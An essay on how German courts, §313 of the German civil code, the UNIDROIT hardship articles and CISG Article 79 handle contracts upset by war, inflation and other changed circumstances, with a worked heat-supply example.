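The Reichsgericht decided *RGZ 100, 129* on 21 September 1920. In 1912 a landlord let premises until 1 April 1915 and agreed to supply the tenant with steam for industrial use at fixed prices. The tenant used an option to extend the lease to the end of March 1920. The war then drove up the cost of coal and labour. By the landlord's account, the steam he supplied between September 1917 and July 1919 cost him 89,000 marks more than the tenant paid for it. The rent for the premises was only 9,362 marks a year, or about 18,000 marks over those 23 months, roughly a fifth of the loss he claimed on the steam.

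He sued for extra payment. As a fallback, he asked the court to declare either that the steam agreement was invalid or that from then on he had to supply steam only at a reasonable price. Both lower courts dismissed the claim. The Berlin court of appeal thought he had simply miscalculated by leaving the possibility of war out of his price.

The Reichsgericht's own wartime decisions were also against him. In *RGZ 86, 397* (1915), a circus operator had taken a circus building for the year from September 1914. He had to stage events on at least 150 days or compensate the caterer and the cloakroom operator at a combined 360 marks for each missing day, which could come to 54,000 marks. When war broke out, he tried to withdraw. The court refused because the circus could still run, even if it made no profit, and he or his brother was putting on shows in another building. It held that good faith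 did not justify shifting his loss to the owner, and added that a judge had no power to adjust the parties' relations to soften the hardships of war.

The court repeated that statement in July 1917. In other wartime cases it released parties from their contracts, but only where the economy had changed so completely that nobody could expect them to keep performing them. Release was of little use to the landlord, who had already delivered the steam and wanted to be paid for it.

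### How the court justified a higher price

The Reichsgericht agreed with the lower courts that the lease did not provide for a change of price, and that the tenant's insistence on the agreed price was not immoral. It relied instead on sections 242 and 325 of the code. Section 242 requires a debtor to perform as good faith demands, and section 325 dealt with impossibility, which the court read as including economic impossibility. The court had already used both provisions to release parties from whole contracts, so it reasoned that it could also take the smaller step of changing one clause in a contract that both parties wished to keep. It also suggested that changed conditions might open a gap in a contract, which a judge would fill like any other gap.

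The court openly abandoned its 1915 statement. It reasoned that the later course of the war, the defeat and the upheaval that followed had made that statement outdated, and that the judge's "first and noblest task" was to satisfy the demands of life. The Cour de cassation had told French judges in 1876 to ignore time and circumstances, but the German judges now treated their experience of both as a reason to intervene.

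To prevent misuse, the court set three conditions. Both parties had to want the contract to continue. The change had to be quite exceptional, as the war had been, and not merely unforeseeable. The judge had to divide the loss fairly, so that relief for one party did not make the other's position unbearable.

The requirement that both parties wish to continue does not fit the facts well. The landlord remained in the lease after 1915 because the tenant had used the option. He had also given notice to end the lease, and his fallback claim was that the steam agreement was invalid. The court seems to have meant only that both parties had carried on with the contract and that the landlord's main claim was for more money.

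The court overturned the dismissal but did not fix a price. It gave no formula for dividing the loss and left the division to the judge's experience and sensitivity to both sides. It did have evidence of how outdated the contract price had become. The Berlin rent control officer had extended the lease by a year from March 1920 and set the price of steam for that year at more than ten times the contract price.

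The judgment did not require the landlord to propose a new price before suing. Another division of the same court introduced that idea less than two years later.

### From presupposition to the basis of the transaction

Besides finding an exceptional change, a judge has to know which circumstances mattered to the contract. The jurist Bernhard Windscheid had offered an answer in 1850. He observed that people who make a promise often take something for granted without making it a condition. He called this a presupposition (*Voraussetzung*) and described it as an undeveloped condition, since the parties had never consciously willed it. It lay between a true condition, which belongs to the contract, and a mere motive, which has no legal effect.

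According to Rösler, the problem with this theory is that it protected one party's assumptions even when the other party did not know and could not have known about them. For example, the buyer of building land described earlier might never tell the seller about the building plans. If the authorities then prohibited building, the seller could lose the sale because of an assumption he had never heard of.

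Paul Oertmann's 1921 book *Geschäftsgrundlage* narrowed the idea. It defined the basis of the transaction as the assumptions that both parties share when they contract and that their decision to contract rests on. One party's assumption counts only if the other could recognise it and did not object. The land buyer would therefore have to make the building plans apparent.

Rösler draws three elements from the later cases. First, at least one party must recognisably have presupposed the circumstance. Second, without it the contract would have been different or would not exist. Third, the other party would reasonably have agreed to write the circumstance into the contract. Rösler considers the third element the most important. A seller who hears about a building plan has not, by that alone, agreed to take the land back if the plan fails.

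The Reichsgericht adopted Oertmann's concept in *RGZ 103, 328*, decided on 3 February 1922. In May 1919 a partner in a spinning mill had agreed to sell his share for 300,000 marks, half of what the two sides thought the business was worth. By Rösler's figures, the mark had then lost 80 per cent of its purchasing power by the beginning of 1920. The buyer insisted on the contract and won in the Dresden court of appeal, which feared "complete lawlessness" if economic changes could release a seller. The Reichsgericht thought this fear was unfounded as long as the courts set limits.

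The buyer had a good argument. The landlord in Berlin had to buy more expensive coal, but the seller of the mill share had no extra costs because he already owned what he had to hand over. Only the value of the share relative to the price had changed. The Reichsgericht replied that the basis of a contract can also collapse when the values exchanged fall out of balance, if the parties had assumed that they would remain equivalent.

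The court left it to the judges in Dresden to find out whether they had. The buyer claimed that the contract was a gamble in which each side had accepted any change in value, whatever its cause. He also said he had guaranteed the seller 300,000 marks at a time when the share might have fetched less. If so, the seller had already had a form of insurance and would owe a reasonable fee for it, even if he could leave the contract.

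### An invitation before withdrawal

The court's third civil senate had allowed judges to change the price of steam, but the second civil senate, which heard the spinning-mill case, denied that courts had any general power to rewrite a contract. Instead, it required the disadvantaged party to first invite the other to pay more. The disadvantaged party could withdraw only if the other refused.

The court derived this from good faith. Leaving a long contract because of events that neither party wanted is a serious step, and the other party should have a chance to adjust to the new situation. No invitation is necessary if the other party has already made clear that it will not pay more.

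The buyer had a strong incentive to accept the seller's request to renegotiate, because refusing meant losing the contract. The seller could ask only for compensation for the fall in the value of money, and the buyer would keep any increase in the mill's value from stronger demand. On Rösler's figure of an 80 per cent fall, the price would have had to rise from 300,000 marks to 1.5 million just to keep its purchasing power. Rösler doubts that a court today would consider such an increase reasonable for the buyer, and expects that it would let the seller withdraw. This is debatable, since the buyer would be paying in marks worth a fifth of the old ones.

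The Reichsgericht's *RGZ 130, 119* (1930) shows how the rule worked between two businesses. In September 1919 a shipyard agreed to build a freight steamer for 8.5 million marks, and the buyer paid the first instalment of 1.7 million. In April 1920 the yard asked for a higher price because the mark was falling. After long discussions the buyer refused, and in January 1921 the yard withdrew. The buyer sued for the ship, lost, and then sued for money.

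The Reichsgericht explained that the yard had been entitled to withdraw both because the economy had changed fundamentally and because the buyer had refused to make allowance for this and renegotiate. The yard had done nothing wrong, so it did not owe the full restitution normally required after a withdrawal. It had to return only its enrichment from the instalment, which the courts assessed at about 288,000 marks in stable money before deducting the yard's counterclaims. The buyer also sought compensation for 4.8 million marks that it said it had kept in a bank for the later instalments, but received none.

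### What "mark for mark" meant

The mill owner and the shipyard could refuse to deliver. A lender could not protect himself this way, because he had handed over the money years earlier, before it lost its value, and could only wait for repayment. The currency law treated all marks as equal regardless of what they could buy, so a debtor who owed 13,000 marks could discharge the debt with 13,000 paper marks. At the end of 1922, when prices were 1,475 times their pre-war level according to Rösler, that sum bought about as much as 9 marks had bought before the war. Prices then rose much faster until November 1923, and someone who had borrowed to buy land could pay off the mortgage with almost worthless money and keep the land.

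Creditors first looked to the Reichstag, which debated a bill to protect mortgage creditors but sent it back to committee and never finished it. Some courts acted sooner. In May 1923 the high court at Darmstadt held that a lender did not have to accept paper marks in repayment of a mortgage loan made in gold marks. *Meeting Mortgages* (1923), a cable report in New Zealand's Evening Post, described the decision as striking at the basis of the German currency system, since debtors, including the state, had until then paid in paper.

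The Reichsgericht took the same step on 28 November 1923, just after Germany had introduced a new currency. The case, *RGZ 107, 78*, concerned a mortgage on land at Lüderitzbucht, in the former colony of German South-West Africa. It secured a debt of 13,000 marks that had fallen due on 1 April 1920. The landowner transferred 18,980 marks to cover the principal and overdue interest, then sued to clear the mortgage from his land. The court accepted in principle that good faith could entitle a creditor to more than the face value of the debt, an increase known as revalorisation (*Aufwertung*). In effect, the judges allowed a general provision of the civil code to override the currency statutes.

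The ruling applied the idea from the spinning-mill case to a money debt. The same question arose for almost every mortgage, bond and savings account in the country, and judges could hardly work out a fair figure for each. Parliament settled it in the summer of 1925 with a statute on the revalorisation of mortgages and other claims, which as a rule gave mortgage creditors a quarter of the original gold value. Gribel's *Gesetz über die Aufwertung von Hypotheken und anderen Ansprüchen* prints the statute with the July 1925 regulations for the special offices that handled revalorisation. In November 1925 the civil senate that had decided the Lüderitzbucht case accepted that the legislature had acted within its powers.

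The sequence partly supports the French argument that the legislature should provide relief from a general crisis. But the German parliament left the matter unfinished until the courts made it impossible to ignore.

### Two cases after 1945

The Bundesgerichtshof, or Federal Court, succeeded the Reichsgericht and kept the doctrine. It applied it sparingly, especially to ordinary inflation.

In the Bundesgerichtshof case *BGH NJW 1959, 2203*, landowners had granted a company the right in 1898 to extract saltpetre for a "dead rent", a fixed 1,200 marks a year. Sixty years later the money had lost two-thirds of its purchasing power, and the landowners claimed 3,600 German marks a year. Karl Larenz, a leading scholar of the doctrine, recommended in an expert opinion raising the rent by 75 per cent, to 2,100 marks.

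The lower court had called the original figure arbitrary and concluded that inflation could not have upset any balance. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, since even an arbitrary sum may reflect what money bought at the time. But it still refused the increase, citing Larenz's own book against his opinion. A shift in value justifies relief only if it far exceeds the risk the party assumed and destroys nearly all of that party's interest in the contract. A rent worth a third of its old value did not meet that test. The court could not decide the matter by arithmetic, and adjusting automatically for inflation would have amounted to writing a gold clause into every long contract.

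The landowners did little better than the marquis de Galliffet at Pélissanne. But the German court examined how far the rent had fallen and left room for relief in a worse case, whereas the Cour de cassation had treated the size of the loss as irrelevant.

The collapse of East Germany produced a case in which the court did adapt the contract. Under the state's economic plan for 1990, one state enterprise had to buy a large machine from an Austrian supplier, and another had to pay the buyer 1,706,000 East German marks. Half of that money was to come from state revenues and half from a bank loan. The state paid nothing, and the bank lent only 376,806.90 marks. After reunification the buyer, by then a private company, sued for the rest, which came to about 664,597 German marks at the conversion rate of two to one.

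The main difficulty in *BGH NJW 1993, 259* (1992) was allocating the risk of a funding shortfall. A debtor who cannot get the loan it was counting on must normally bear the consequences. The Berlin court of appeal had therefore divided only the loss of the state revenues and left the failure of the loan with the defendant. The Bundesgerichtshof thought this made the result depend on how the state's financing plan happened to divide the funding. The defendant had to follow the plan and had no influence over how much would come from either source. Both parties had assumed that the state would ensure the full amount, so the whole shortfall had to be shared.

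| German marks (rounded) | Court of appeal | Equal split of the whole shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding sum | 664,597 | 664,597 |
| Part of the sum that the parties share | 426,500 | 664,597 |
| Half of that part, which the buyer bears | 213,250 | 332,298 |
| Defendant still pays | 451,347 | 332,298 |

The last column follows from the court's reasoning, although the court sent the case back without setting a final sum. It refused to reduce the defendant's share further because the buyer had borrowed the full price of the machine. It also said that when parties have bargained freely, a judge may look for the terms reasonable people would have chosen if they had foreseen the event. These two enterprises had never bargained, so the judges could only divide the loss fairly.

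### How the doctrine entered the code

German lawyers debated for decades whether to put this case law into a statute. The German jurists' congress took up the question in 1953, and Kegel (1953) prepared its opinion, *Empfiehlt es sich, den Einfluß grundlegender Veränderungen des Wirtschaftslebens auf Verträge*. According to Rösler, the reform that produced section 313 went back to a proposal of the late 1970s, and a government commission published an almost identical text in 1992. The immediate reason for the reform was a European directive on consumer sales. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2001) gives 31 December 2001 as the deadline for putting it into German law. The government used the opportunity to reform the law of obligations much more widely than the directive required.

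According to the official reasons for the reform, in Bundestag paper 14/6040 of May 2001, the doctrine worked well in practice and its only defect was its absence from the code. The drafters intended section 313 to keep the doctrine's strict requirements unchanged.

Paragraph 1 of §313 allows a party to demand adaptation for changed circumstances if four conditions are all met. The circumstances must have changed decisively after the parties made the contract. They must not have been part of the contract's content, because otherwise the contract governs. The parties must be shown to have been likely to make a different contract, or none, if they had foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold one of them to the unchanged terms, given all the circumstances and especially how the contract or the law distributes the risk.

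The drafters named three typical cases: the balance between the two performances is upset, performance becomes harder, or the contract loses its purpose. They also recorded a distinction between the "great" basis of the transaction, which concerns general catastrophes such as war, currency collapse or natural disaster, and the "small" basis, which covers everything else. Disputes over shop rents during the pandemic later tested how the doctrine deals with such a catastrophe.

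Paragraph 1 does not mention foreseeability. The drafters explained that a party's claim will usually fail if the party could have foreseen the change, particularly if it could have taken precautions, but that the courts had allowed exceptions.

**Mistaken shared assumptions.** Paragraph 2 of §313 covers contracts whose basis was missing from the start. In a case the Reichsgericht decided in 1922 (*RGZ 105, 406*), two Germans met in Moscow in 1920, and one lent the other, a former prisoner of war, 30,000 Soviet roubles. The borrower signed notes promising to pay 7,500 marks on his return to Germany, but the roubles were worth only 300 marks. Becker, in *Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage*, turns the case into a student exercise in which both men believe a rouble is worth 25 pfennigs when it is worth one. This is not a case of hardship, because no later event upset the contract, but the code treats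 the error like a change of circumstances. The same paragraph applies when only one party holds the false belief and the other accepts it without forming a view.

§313(3) lets the disadvantaged party withdraw only if adaptation is impossible or would be unreasonable for one side. That party has to declare its withdrawal, because the contract does not end automatically. In a continuing contract, such as a lease or a long-term supply contract, it instead gives notice, which ends the contract for the future.

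Withdrawal is therefore harder under §313(3) than under the spinning-mill judgment of 1922, which let the seller withdraw if the buyer would not pay more. Now a refusal does not by itself release the disadvantaged party, because that party can still sue for adaptation.

### The heat supplier under section 313

The heat supplier described earlier agreed to a price of 100 euros a unit for ten years, and its cost has risen from 80 euros a unit to 180. Suppose the rise comes after four years and the supplier sells 100,000 units a year. It made a profit of 8 million euros in those four years. It now loses 8 million a year, and will lose 48 million over the remaining six years if its cost stays at 180 euros.

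A change on this scale is clearly decisive. The contract must also not address fuel prices, since any clause linking the price of heat to the cost of fuel would apply first. It is harder for the supplier to show what the parties would otherwise have agreed. The supplier will argue that both would have linked the price to the cost of fuel. The customer may reply that it wanted a fixed price because fuel prices move, and would have signed with another supplier.

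That reply raises the distribution of risk, the point on which the claim is most likely to fail. Under a fixed price, the supplier normally bears the risk that its costs will rise, as a German oil importer learned after the crisis of 1973. Under the test from the mining-rent case, however, the supplier has a better claim than the landowners had. The landowners received less in real terms than they had expected, but the supplier has to spend money to perform, and one bad year wipes out its earnings from four good ones. A court would probably refuse relief for an ordinary swing in fuel prices. It might grant relief if a war had cut off the normal sources of supply, because a fixed price does not obviously cover that risk.

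If the supplier succeeds, the court must still choose a price. The table adds a third option to the prices of 200 and 150 euros worked out earlier, in which the supplier bears part of the increase as ordinary business risk.

| How the increase of 100 euros is divided | New price | Supplier's margin per unit | Customer's extra cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bears all of it | 200 | +20 | +100 |
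| Equal shares | 150 | −30 | +50 |
| Supplier bears the first 30 as ordinary risk, then equal shares | 135 | −45 | +35 |

A price of 200 would be hard to reconcile with the steam judgment, which did not allow the court to put the whole loss on the other party. Equal shares would follow the East German case, but the court chose that solution for enterprises that had never negotiated. The last method may come closer to what two businesses would have agreed in advance. However, the figure of 30 is invented, and a judge would have to justify any such figure from the contract.

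If the customer cannot pay even 135 euros, perhaps because it cannot pass the increase on to its tenants, adaptation might be unreasonable for the customer. The supplier could then give notice and end the contract for the future.

### What the legislature expected of talks

The drafters considered and rejected wording under which a contract simply "is to be adapted". Judges and scholars had long disagreed about how adaptation comes about. In the mining-rent case, the Bundesgerichtshof had said that a judge applying good faith only declares a change the law has already made. But in 1952, when it considered whether people with old Volkswagen savings contracts could claim a car at a reduced price, the same court had spoken of reshaping contracts.

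Section 313 gives the disadvantaged party a claim against the other party instead. The Bundestag paper justifies this choice on grounds of legal certainty and adds that the parties should first negotiate the adaptation themselves. In court, the disadvantaged party can sue directly for what the adapted contract would give it. The heat supplier, for example, could demand payment at 150 euros a unit without first obtaining a separate judgment changing the price.

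The drafters expected the parties to negotiate first but did not write this into §313, which sets no deadline for requesting talks and no penalty for ignoring a request. This helps explain why, under the prevailing view since 2002, a party can go straight to court. The section also does not say what happens when one party asks for talks and the other will not cooperate, a question that reached the Federal Court in 2011 in a dispute over a land swap.

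## The hardship articles of the UNIDROIT Principles

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, first published in 1994, deal with hardship in Articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3. The first step of the remedy is a request for renegotiation, whereas section 313 of the German code does not mention talks between the parties. UNIDROIT has since revised its official comments on the hardship articles but not their wording.

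### How model rules come to bind anyone

Experts drafted the Principles without instructions from governments, and the text is neither a statute nor a treaty. Maskow (1992), in *Hardship and Force Majeure*, thought the experts' independence helped, because governments tend to defend their own legal concepts, but he expected the Principles to carry less authority than a convention.

The simplest way to make the Principles apply is to name them in the contract. If the contract names no law, arbitrators may choose them. Unilex (2017), a database of decisions that refer to the Principles, gives an example from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose arbitration rules let a tribunal apply the "rules of law" it considers appropriate. An Indian seller and a Romanian buyer had not chosen a law, and in the dispute each referred to its own national law. The tribunal based its decision on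 the Principles instead. Arbitrators do not always agree on whether to apply the Principles. In ICC case 7110, according to Trans-Lex, an online collection of transnational commercial law, only a majority of the tribunal held that they governed the contracts.

Tribunals also use the Principles to support their reading of the national law that governs a contract. An ICC tribunal in Zurich decided a case in 1996 in which a Turkish buyer had refused to pay the agreed advance on a lump-sugar machine from a Dutch manufacturer. Dutch law governed the contract, and the tribunal referred to the Principles as the prevailing view in international commercial contracts (Unilex 1996). Courts have also used the hardship articles to fill a gap in the United Nations sales convention. A company may therefore face these articles without having agreed to them.

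### What counts as hardship

Under Article 6.2.1, a party must perform even if performance has become more onerous. UNIDROIT's example is a carrier that has agreed to ship goods every month for two years at a fixed rate. Fuel prices rise after a political crisis, and the carrier asks for 5 per cent more. It has no right to the increase, because it bears the risk that its performance will cost more.

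The exception, defined in Article 6.2.2, requires events that fundamentally alter the equilibrium of the contract, either because one party's performance costs more or because what it receives is worth less. Maskow points out that this test is objective. The parties need not have made the old circumstances a basis of their relationship, though whether they did is a central question in German law. Four further conditions limit the exception.

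The events must occur, or become known to the disadvantaged party, after the parties have made the contract.

Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a party can rely on hardship only if it could not reasonably have taken the events into account when it signed. UNIDROIT gives the example of a supplier that agrees to deliver crude oil at a fixed price for five years, although political tensions in the region are already acute. War breaks out two years later and the oil price rises, but the supplier cannot rely on hardship. A change that had already begun at signing can still qualify if it speeds up dramatically. For example, if a currency has been losing value slowly and then falls by 80 per cent after a political crisis, the party that receives payment in that currency can normally rely on hardship.

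The events must be beyond the disadvantaged party's control.

Finally, the disadvantaged party must not have assumed the risk. A party can assume a risk implicitly, for example by entering into a speculative deal. An insurer that covers ships against war cannot demand a higher premium if three wars break out at once.

Hardship affects only performance still due when the change occurs. UNIDROIT illustrates this with a four-year contract to store waste at a fixed price per ton. After two years, the government prescribes prices ten times higher. The storage company can invoke hardship for the remaining two years, but not for the waste it has already taken.

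### The 50 per cent guide

The articles give no figure for a "fundamental" change, but the first edition of the comments did. UNIDROIT (1994) considered a change of 50 per cent or more in the cost or value of the parties' performances "likely" to be fundamental if those performances could be measured precisely in money. Maskow had proposed the same number two years earlier, but as a minimum that the disadvantaged party should normally have to meet.

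Mauro, in *Using the UNIDROIT Principles to Preserve Long-Term Contracts in Times of Pandemic*, reports that UNIDROIT deleted the 50% guide in the 2004 edition. The comment still includes a sentence from 1994 stating that the answer depends on the circumstances. UNIDROIT also revised an example about a builder who has to import machinery, so that the builder's costs now rise "dramatically" instead of "by more than 50%". According to Lexpera, a Turkish legal database, the threshold proved too low in practice.

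Another weakness of the figure was that it reflected the change in cost but not the margin. In the heat supply contract, a rise of 50 per cent takes the supplier's cost from 80 euros a unit to 120, so at a price of 100 euros it loses 20 euros on each unit. If the price had been 150 euros, the same rise would have left a profit of 30 euros a unit, and few people would call that hardship.

The 50 per cent figure also applied equally to rising costs and falling values, although the two are not equivalent. Suppose that inflation halves the value of money and the supplier's costs keep pace with it. Measured in euros of the year of signing, the supplier now receives 50 euros for heat that costs 80 to make, and loses 30. A 50 per cent fall in the value of the price therefore hurts this supplier more than a 50 per cent rise in its costs. Removing the figure was probably right, although it leaves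 parties little basis for predicting a ruling.

### The heat supplier under Article 6.2.2

Suppose the supplier burns gas that arrives by pipeline. After four of the ten years, a war closes the pipeline and the cost of a unit of heat rises from 80 euros to 180.

| Requirement | The heat supplier's position |
|---|---|
| Fundamental alteration | Cost rises by 125 per cent, to 80 euros above the price |
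| Event after signing | The war begins in the fifth year |
| Supplier could not reasonably have taken it into account | Nothing pointed to a conflict when the parties signed |
| Beyond the supplier's control | The supplier has no influence over the war or the pipeline |
| Risk not assumed | The contract fixes the price and does not mention fuel costs or a loss of supply |

As under section 313, the customer will point to the fixed price and dispute the last line. The carrier example supports the customer for ordinary increases. But the price was also fixed in the crude oil example, where UNIDROIT rejects the supplier's claim because the war was foreseeable. It would not have needed that reason if a fixed price always placed the whole risk on the supplier. On this reading, the heat supplier meets all the requirements.

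The supplier's claim would fail if, when the parties signed, the two countries along the pipeline had already been threatening each other with war and the newspapers had reported it. The supplier could then reasonably have taken the war into account by asking for a price clause or buying gas from elsewhere. Its losses would be the same as before, but a party has to meet every condition for hardship. Article 6.2.1 would therefore apply on its own, and the supplier would have to deliver at 100 euros for the remaining six years.

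### From the request to the court

Under Article 6.2.3, a party disadvantaged by hardship may request renegotiations, but it must do so without undue delay and give its reasons. UNIDROIT treats a request without reasons as a late one, unless the reasons are obvious. A late request does not forfeit the right to renegotiate, but it may affect whether a court finds hardship and what remedy it orders. For example, a supplier that delivers without complaint for two years will find it hard to argue that the price was ruinous.

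If the contract already adjusts the price automatically, for example through an index, the supplier cannot demand renegotiation over a change that the index covers, but it can if the cause lies outside the clause. UNIDROIT's example is a builder whose price follows the cost of materials and labour, and who then has to comply with new safety rules. Maskow was stricter and thought an index clause could imply that the disadvantaged party must bear any increase the clause leaves out. UNIDROIT's position seems fairer where nobody had the new cost in mind, but a party that wants to rely on it should not describe its index as a complete solution.

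The heat supplier must normally keep delivering during the talks, at a loss of about 667,000 euros a month. UNIDROIT accepts exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances. In its example, new safety rules require a builder to install additional apparatus in a plant. The builder may take the time it needs to comply, and may withhold the apparatus until the parties agree on its price. This exception would not help the heat supplier, because its customer is asking for the same heat as before.

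If the parties have not agreed within a reasonable time, either may go to court, which here includes an arbitral tribunal. How long is reasonable depends on how complex the matter is.

The court may terminate the contract on a date and terms it fixes, or adapt it to restore its equilibrium, but only "if reasonable". Commenting on the draft, Maskow thought a court had to adapt the contract if it could not reasonably terminate it. The published comments, however, also allow the court to order further negotiations or leave the terms unchanged.

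An order to restore the equilibrium does not by itself determine the price. A price of 200 euros would restore the heat supplier's old margin, while 225 would restore the old ratio of price to cost. The UNIDROIT Principles do not automatically require either result. The court should share the losses fairly, considering how much risk each side took and how far the party receiving the performance still benefits from it. The customer needs the heat as much as ever, which favours a higher price, but the supplier accepted at least the ordinary risk of rising fuel costs, which favours a lower one. Trans-Lex's *Principle VIII.2* (2016) follows a similar pattern but gives a more definite rule for cases where a tribunal cannot restore the original equilibrium. The tribunal should then divide the losses equally, which would give a price of 150 euros.

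UNIDROIT illustrates how a court may respond to hardship with the example of an importer who has agreed to buy beer for three years. After two years, the importer's country bans alcohol. If the importer can still sell the beer in a neighbouring country at a lower price, the court may keep the contract in force and reduce the contract price. If the importer cannot, the court may end the contract and make the importer pay for the last consignment, which is already on its way.

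Setting new contract terms is closer to a commercial decision than a legal one, so arbitrators need authority to do it under the arbitration law of the place where the tribunal sits. According to Trans-Lex, they will usually have this authority if the contract contains a hardship clause.

### Does Article 6.2.3 create a duty?

Article 6.2.3 entitles the disadvantaged party to request talks but does not expressly require the other side to take part. The comments, however, apply the Principles' general duties of good faith and co-operation to both the request and the talks. The disadvantaged party must honestly believe that there is hardship and may not make the request as a tactical move. Both parties must then negotiate constructively, without obstruction, and provide all the necessary information. Article 1.7 prohibits the parties from excluding or limiting the duty of good faith.

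Some readers have found a duty to renegotiate in these articles. Maskow wrote that rules on hardship "create obligations, a program" for changing the original terms. In Trans-Lex's own version, the disadvantaged party "may claim" renegotiation from the other, and a claim normally implies that the other party owes something. Mauro stays closer to the text, describing a right to request renegotiation, followed by good-faith talks that need not end in agreement.

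The narrower reading is more convincing. The Principles of European Contract Law contain an express duty to negotiate, and the UNIDROIT Principles do not. The comments also cover the case where the other party ignores the request completely, and the only consequence they mention is that either party may go to court, not that it may claim damages. The heat supplier's customer would act inconsistently with good faith if it withheld information or used delaying tactics. But if it attends the talks, explains why it cannot pay more and rejects every proposal, it has done what the comments require.

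Good faith during renegotiations has rarely come up in litigation. Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* lists only two decisions on it, compared with 14 on the right to request renegotiations.

### How tribunals have used the articles

Of the 1,609 decisions in the Unilex database, 40 are listed under the definition of hardship and 32 under its effects. The lists can overlap, and they include decisions that mention the articles only in support of another rule. Seven decisions deal with withholding performance, the most recent from a Russian appeal court in March 2024.

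The Berlin Arbitration Court was one of the earliest tribunals to use the articles, and it did so before UNIDROIT had published them. After the collapse of the socialist economies, the court heard disputes between former East German trading enterprises and their partners in other formerly socialist countries. The standard terms for this trade covered force majeure but not hardship. In case 126/90, the court cited the draft hardship articles as an additional argument for finding hardship and for determining its consequences. Maskow reports that most of these disputes were settled, and that the draft articles also played a part in the settlement discussions.

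An arbitral tribunal in São Paulo reached the opposite result on 9 February 2009. Philippe's *Arbitration International Contracts and Hardship* reports that the tribunal refused relief because changes in short-term electricity prices were part of the seller's risk. The tribunal cited Article 6.2.1 for the rule that extra cost alone is not hardship. As in Berlin, the Principles supported the decision but were not its main legal basis.

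The Berlin disputes followed the end of an economic system, while the São Paulo case involved prices on a short-term electricity market, which are expected to move. The São Paulo result is more typical, since Lexpera describes successful hardship defences as rare.

### The draft for investment contracts

UNIDROIT and the ICC are now preparing rules for investment contracts between a state or state body and a foreign investor, for example over a concession to distribute water or electricity. UNIDROIT's *Summary Report* (2026) records that the working group discussed hardship in January 2026. UNIDROIT's *Draft Summary Conclusions* (2026) show that its Governing Council authorised a consultation in May. According to the ICC (2026), the consultation was open until 15 September. The Council next meets on 9 December but has not set a date for approving the draft rules.

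The consultation draft by UNIDROIT (2026) applies Articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3 as they stand, without adding a new principle on hardship, and its commentary explains how they fit investment contracts. Renegotiation should be the main effect of hardship, because termination could interrupt a public service and cost the investor the money it has put into the project.

The draft separates hardship from losses that the state causes by changing its laws. The parties can protect the investor against those losses with a stabilisation clause. Under one type of clause, the parties "shall renegotiate in good faith" if a state measure substantially reduces the investor's expected return. Article 6.2.3 contains no such express duty. The state should in principle bear the full cost of its own measure, whereas the parties share a loss from hardship.

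UNIDROIT also considers which equilibrium the talks should restore, since a long contract may have changed several times before the event that caused the hardship. It suggests that the parties could aim for the position immediately before that event. If the heat supplier and its customer had agreed on a price of 110 euros in the third year, when the cost was 95, the margin to restore would be 15 euros rather than the original 20.

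The commentary also discusses compensation like that in the Bordeaux gas case. UNIDROIT doubts that this approach transfers easily to international arbitration. A French court can decide what the general interest requires in France, but a tribunal cannot readily substitute its own view of the public interest for that of the state concerned.

The draft is least settled on adaptation by a court or tribunal. Judges and arbitrators may struggle with the technical and financial details of a large project, so UNIDROIT suggests that the parties might limit the effects of hardship to renegotiation. Many businesses share this concern, and the ICC's 2003 model hardship clause allowed only termination if talks failed. But UNIDROIT also recognises that adaptation is sometimes the only way out of a crisis, and that the prospect of it gives the other party a strong reason to compromise. The ICC's 2020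 clause lets the parties choose between termination and adaptation when they sign.

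## The steel tubes case and Article 79 of the CISG

In 2009 Belgium's highest court applied the UNIDROIT Principles to a Dutch buyer's contracts for steel tubes, which fell under the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). The convention governs most commercial sales between businesses in different member states, unless the parties exclude it. Magnus (2026), in *The CISG and Unforeseeable Events*, counts 97 member states. The convention does not mention hardship, and its closest provision is Article 79, which excuses a party from paying damages if an "impediment" caused its failure to perform.

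### The conditions of Article 79

Under paragraph 1, the party that has failed to perform must prove that it meets three conditions.

The impediment must be beyond the party's control. The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars, gives floods, epidemics, wars and new legislation as examples. A party remains responsible for trouble that begins in its own business, such as a shortage of money or the death of a key manager. The Council counts strikes among a party's own risks, while Magnus counts them as outside events.

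The party must also have had no reason to take the impediment into account when it signed. Magnus considers an event foreseeable if a reasonable merchant would have expected it in roughly the form it took. A vague sense that something may go wrong is not enough. In his example, an American importer that bought fish for restaurants in January 2020 could not have foreseen that the authorities would close restaurants in March, but an importer that bought after they announced the closure could have.

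Finally, the party must have been unable to avoid or overcome the impediment or its consequences. A seller whose supplier fails to perform normally has to buy elsewhere. The CISG Advisory Council's *Exemption of Liability for Damages Under Article 79 of the CISG* (2007), known as Opinion 7, describes a German case about wax for protecting vine grafts. The seller had forwarded its supplier's wax without opening the package, and the wax did not work. The German Federal Court held the seller liable in 1999, because a seller takes on the risk of obtaining goods that match the contract. Paragraph 2 is stricter for a party that hands its performance over to an independent third person, because both of them must meet the conditions.

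The excuse lasts only as long as the impediment (paragraph 3). The party must also give notice within a reasonable time (paragraph 4). If it does not, it is still excused but must pay for any loss that the lack of notice causes.

Paragraph 5 limits the excuse to damages and leaves the other party all its other rights. For example, a buyer can still end the contract if the failure amounts to a fundamental breach. Read literally, the paragraph also lets the buyer keep demanding performance, which hardly matters when performance is impossible. At the 1980 diplomatic conference in Vienna, the delegates rejected a German proposal to exclude this right, partly because they expected no difficulty in practice. But a seller in hardship can still deliver, so an excuse from damages is worth very little to that seller if the buyer can insist on delivery.

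### Can a change in price be an impediment?

The drafting history gives some support to the view that Article 79 does not cover hardship. The working group that prepared the convention considered but did not adopt a proposal to let a party end or adjust a contract that threatened it with "excessive damages". At the Vienna conference, Norway proposed that a temporary excuse should become permanent if circumstances had meanwhile changed so much that performance would be manifestly unreasonable. Several delegations supported the idea, but the French delegate objected that it might look like an acceptance of imprévision, and the proposal failed.

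In Opinion 7, the Council replied that the delegates had never specifically discussed economic hardship, so their votes did not settle the question. That is true of the formal debate, but the French objection concerned the hardship doctrine. Magnus, who wants Article 79 to cover hardship, concedes that the drafting history weighs against that reading.

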